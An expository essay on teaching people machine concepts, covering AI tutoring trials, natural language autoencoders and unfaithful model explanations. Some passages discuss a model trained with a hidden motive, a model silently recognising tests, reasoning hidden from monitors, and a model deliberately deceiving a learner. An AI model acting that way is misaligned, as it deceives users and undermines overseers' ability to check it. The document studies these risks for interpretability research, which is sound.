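Kim and colleagues would measure understanding by prediction. Let x be an input, y the model's output and f a function that gives the model's verdict on a concept:

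c = f(x, y)

The learner predicts the model's verdict on new cases, and her score is the share she gets right. Suppose a model labels 50 of 100 new responses "good". If a person predicts 55 of the 100 labels correctly before the conversation and 80 afterwards, she has learned something about the model's concept of "good".

But she might have learned only a shortcut. If the model usually rates long responses highly, "long means good" could be enough to score 75. The test therefore needs long responses that the model rates low and short ones that it rates high. When nobody can obtain the model's output, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring performance instead, such as whether a chess player's rating rises.

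Such experiments would be expensive and hard to repeat, because each learner's questions change the lesson. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as substitute students while developing a method for teaching people. They also warn that models often can't explain their own behaviour, just as native speakers can use correct grammar without being able to state its rules. Their examples are all hypothetical, and they report no lesson with a real student.

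### Trials of AI tutors

Trials in ordinary academic subjects are the best evidence so far on whether talking with an AI system helps people learn faster. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with 194 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard. In the first week, half the students studied a topic at home with an AI tutor, while the other half covered it in an active-learning class. In the second week, the groups swapped methods and studied a new topic.

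The median score rose from 2.75 before the lessons to 4.5 with the tutor and 3.5 in class. Students spent a median of 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with 60 minutes in class, so they gained nearly three times as much per minute with the tutor. This is a strong result because the class used active learning, which already works better than lectures. But the trial covered only two lessons, and students took the test straight afterwards, so it doesn't show how much they remembered months later.

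Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a very different result in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. They randomly assigned high-school mathematics classes in Turkey, with nearly a thousand students in total, to three conditions. One group practised with ordinary materials. Another could also use a standard chat interface to GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The third used a version of GPT-4 designed to give hints instead of answers.

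During practice, the chat group scored 48% higher than the students without AI, and the hint group scored 127% higher. All the students then took an exam without AI. The chat group scored 17% lower than the students who had practiced without it, apparently because many had relied too heavily on the tool. The hint group did about as well as the students who had practiced without AI, so even the better design produced no clear gain in learning.

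An overseer could be misled in the same way. If she judges a system's decisions well with an AI assistant's help, she may still not have learned the concepts involved. Only testing her on new cases without the assistant would show whether she had. Cohn claims that nobody gains deep understanding passively, which would explain why hints did less harm than answers.

Both trials used GPT-4, and tutors based on newer models may teach better. But both tutors relied on material from people who already understood the subject. The Harvard team gave its tutor worked solutions, and the Turkish teachers supplied solutions, common mistakes and advice on feedback. No person can write that material for a machine-only concept, so the machine would have to.

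### Translating internal activity into text

A model's internal activity might provide some of the missing material. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method that turns this activity directly into English. It starts with an activation, the list of numbers that represents the state of a model at one point in its processing. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, writes a short description of the activation. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers. If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction, training tries to reduce the squared distance between them:

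error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The idea is that if the reconstructor can recover an activation from its description, the description must contain a good deal of information about the activation. Nobody has to label the activations by hand. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reports that the reconstructions capture about 60% to 80% of the variation in activations for three Claude models. This measure compares numbers, not meanings, so the remaining 20% to 40% could contain important concepts or mostly unimportant detail.

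When Claude was about to finish a rhyming couplet, descriptions of its activations included a plan to end on "rabbit". Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to Claude's internal state. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

Anthropic also tested whether the method could uncover a hidden motive. Its researchers had trained a model to behave oddly in dozens of ways, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, all for the same underlying reason. AI agents then audited the model without access to its training data. Auditors with these descriptions identified the reason in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).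 Because the auditors were AI agents, the test doesn't show how much a person would learn from reading the same text.

Anthropic also developed the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words an intermediate state is pushing the model towards. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate ideas in a model's reasoning, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. The output consists of words or word pieces already in the model's vocabulary, so a reader still has to work out what they mean together.

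#### How far to trust the translations

The descriptions sometimes contain false details. In one case, the verbalizer's description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", attributed to a text that didn't contain it. Readers can catch this error by checking the original text, but they can't easily check a claim about the model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes in the descriptions and tries to confirm findings by other methods.

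More training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the rate of false claims about the text does not fall as training continues. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, finds that descriptions become more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also contain more unsupported details. Chen proposes training the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that would fit a description, instead of a single best guess. In tests on three model families, this kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

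*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a likely reason for the false details. Researchers tested whether a scoring model rated the true description of an activation higher than an alternative. It did in all 320 comparisons when the alternatives described different activations. When the alternatives were fluent descriptions of the same activation with one, two or four claims changed to false ones, it rated the true description higher only 56% to 64% of the time, against 50% for chance. A description can therefore be specific enough to pick out the right activation and still contain false claims that the scoring model mostly fails to detect.

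Reconstruction rewards text that distinguishes one activation from another, even if the text is false. For example, if the verbalizer used "a ship in a storm" only to mean tax law, the reconstructor could learn that code and recover the activation as well as it would from an accurate description. Developers discourage such codes by first training the verbalizer on ordinary summaries and penalising it for drifting from that style. This keeps the English readable but doesn't ensure that it is accurate.

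Lindsey (December 2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could pay off within about 18 months. The team is concerned that what models write will reveal less and less of their reasoning, so it sees a more urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor internal activity directly. That is a reasonable choice for catching misbehaviour, but a monitor can detect a problem without teaching people a concept they can use.

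#### Concepts that have no words

A verbalizer writes in English, so it can't name a concept that English has no word for. It could describe the concept at length using familiar ones, which would be enough if the concept is in the definable vocabulary. It could also describe a similar familiar concept and lose the difference, or use ordinary words as a private code, as Gemma seems to do with "lack". We couldn't tell from a high reconstruction score which of these had happened.

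People might learn machine concepts faster if the verbalizer handled combinations consistently, so that its text for two features together reflected its text for each one separately. They could then learn a few odd phrases and use them to understand many others. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that earlier work had not tested whether the translations have this structure.

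A neologism needs no English equivalent, because its meaning comes from examples. Researchers could use a translation of an activation to find a promising pattern, give the pattern a new word, generate cases with and without it, and let people practise on them. Each step exists in some form, but the studies described here did not combine them to teach a person. Researchers would have to judge the method by the learner's performance, because a text that lets another network rebuild an activation may mean nothing to her.

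### Persuasive explanations that are not true

The most serious objection to learning from AI is that a model can give a clear, persuasive explanation that has little to do with how it decides. Suppose a network classifies moles from photographs by detecting the ruler that doctors tend to place beside suspicious ones, but a language model explains its decisions by pointing to the mole's irregular border.

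Irregular borders are a real warning sign, so a student who accepts the network's explanation may become better at diagnosis. A legible system could use the same concept. But the student will be wrong about how this network works and will trust it for the wrong reason. An unfaithful explanation can therefore add a useful concept to the human vocabulary without helping anyone check the system that gave the explanation.

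A person learning a machine concept may think a network responds to a mole's irregular border when it actually responds to a ruler in the photograph. Testing her on ordinary photographs may not expose the mistake. If irregular borders and rulers usually appear together, both theories predict the network's answers equally well. Researchers would need to separate them, for example by removing the ruler from a photograph of an irregular mole and adding one beside a smooth mole. If the network's answer changes with the ruler, the border explanation is false.

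Researchers can run a similar test inside a model. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment at Anthropic in which a Claude model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. An analysis suggested that the model first represented "Texas" and then answered "Austin". When researchers suppressed the Texas feature and put a California feature in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". This result supports the explanation more strongly than plausibility alone would, because the test could have proved the explanation wrong.

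Interventions have limits too. Šekrst and Geld note that this kind of analysis takes a lot of human effort for each prompt. The results can also fit several explanations. Anthropic's translations suggested that Claude recognised a coding exercise as a test in 16% of cases but never wrote this down. When researchers made prompts more realistic or changed the relevant internal state, the measure changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same would happen if the state represented artificial wording instead of a belief about being tested.

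Another approach is to set up cases where researchers already know the truth. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether translations reveal that a hint misled a model, or that the model silently made something up. They improved the results by using activity from several layers and positions, and also reduced the number of false claims. All their measures improved early in training, but longer training sometimes made the translations worse at finding these problems. Developers who judge translations only by the reconstruction score could therefore stop training too late.

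Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable alternative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. A student who learns from what such a model writes may miss the most important steps.

If a model deliberately deceives its student, conversation could make the deception more effective, because a model that can predict what will convince her can also produce more convincing lies. Kim and colleagues concede that agentic interpretability may be unsuitable for such models, and recommend direct inspection for high-stakes safety work. They also propose questioning a model while altering its internal activity, which would make it harder for the model to keep a false story consistent.

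A trial could test whether people learn anything useful from a model's explanations. Three groups would study the same examples of a machine's concept. One would see only the examples, another would also read the model's explanation, and the third would instead read an equally fluent version with a false main claim. Everyone would then predict how the machine would classify new cases for which the two explanations imply different answers. If the second group did no better than the first, they would have learned nothing from the explanation beyond what the examples showed. If readers of the false version were just as confident as readers of the original, confidence would not indicate whether readers had understood the concept.
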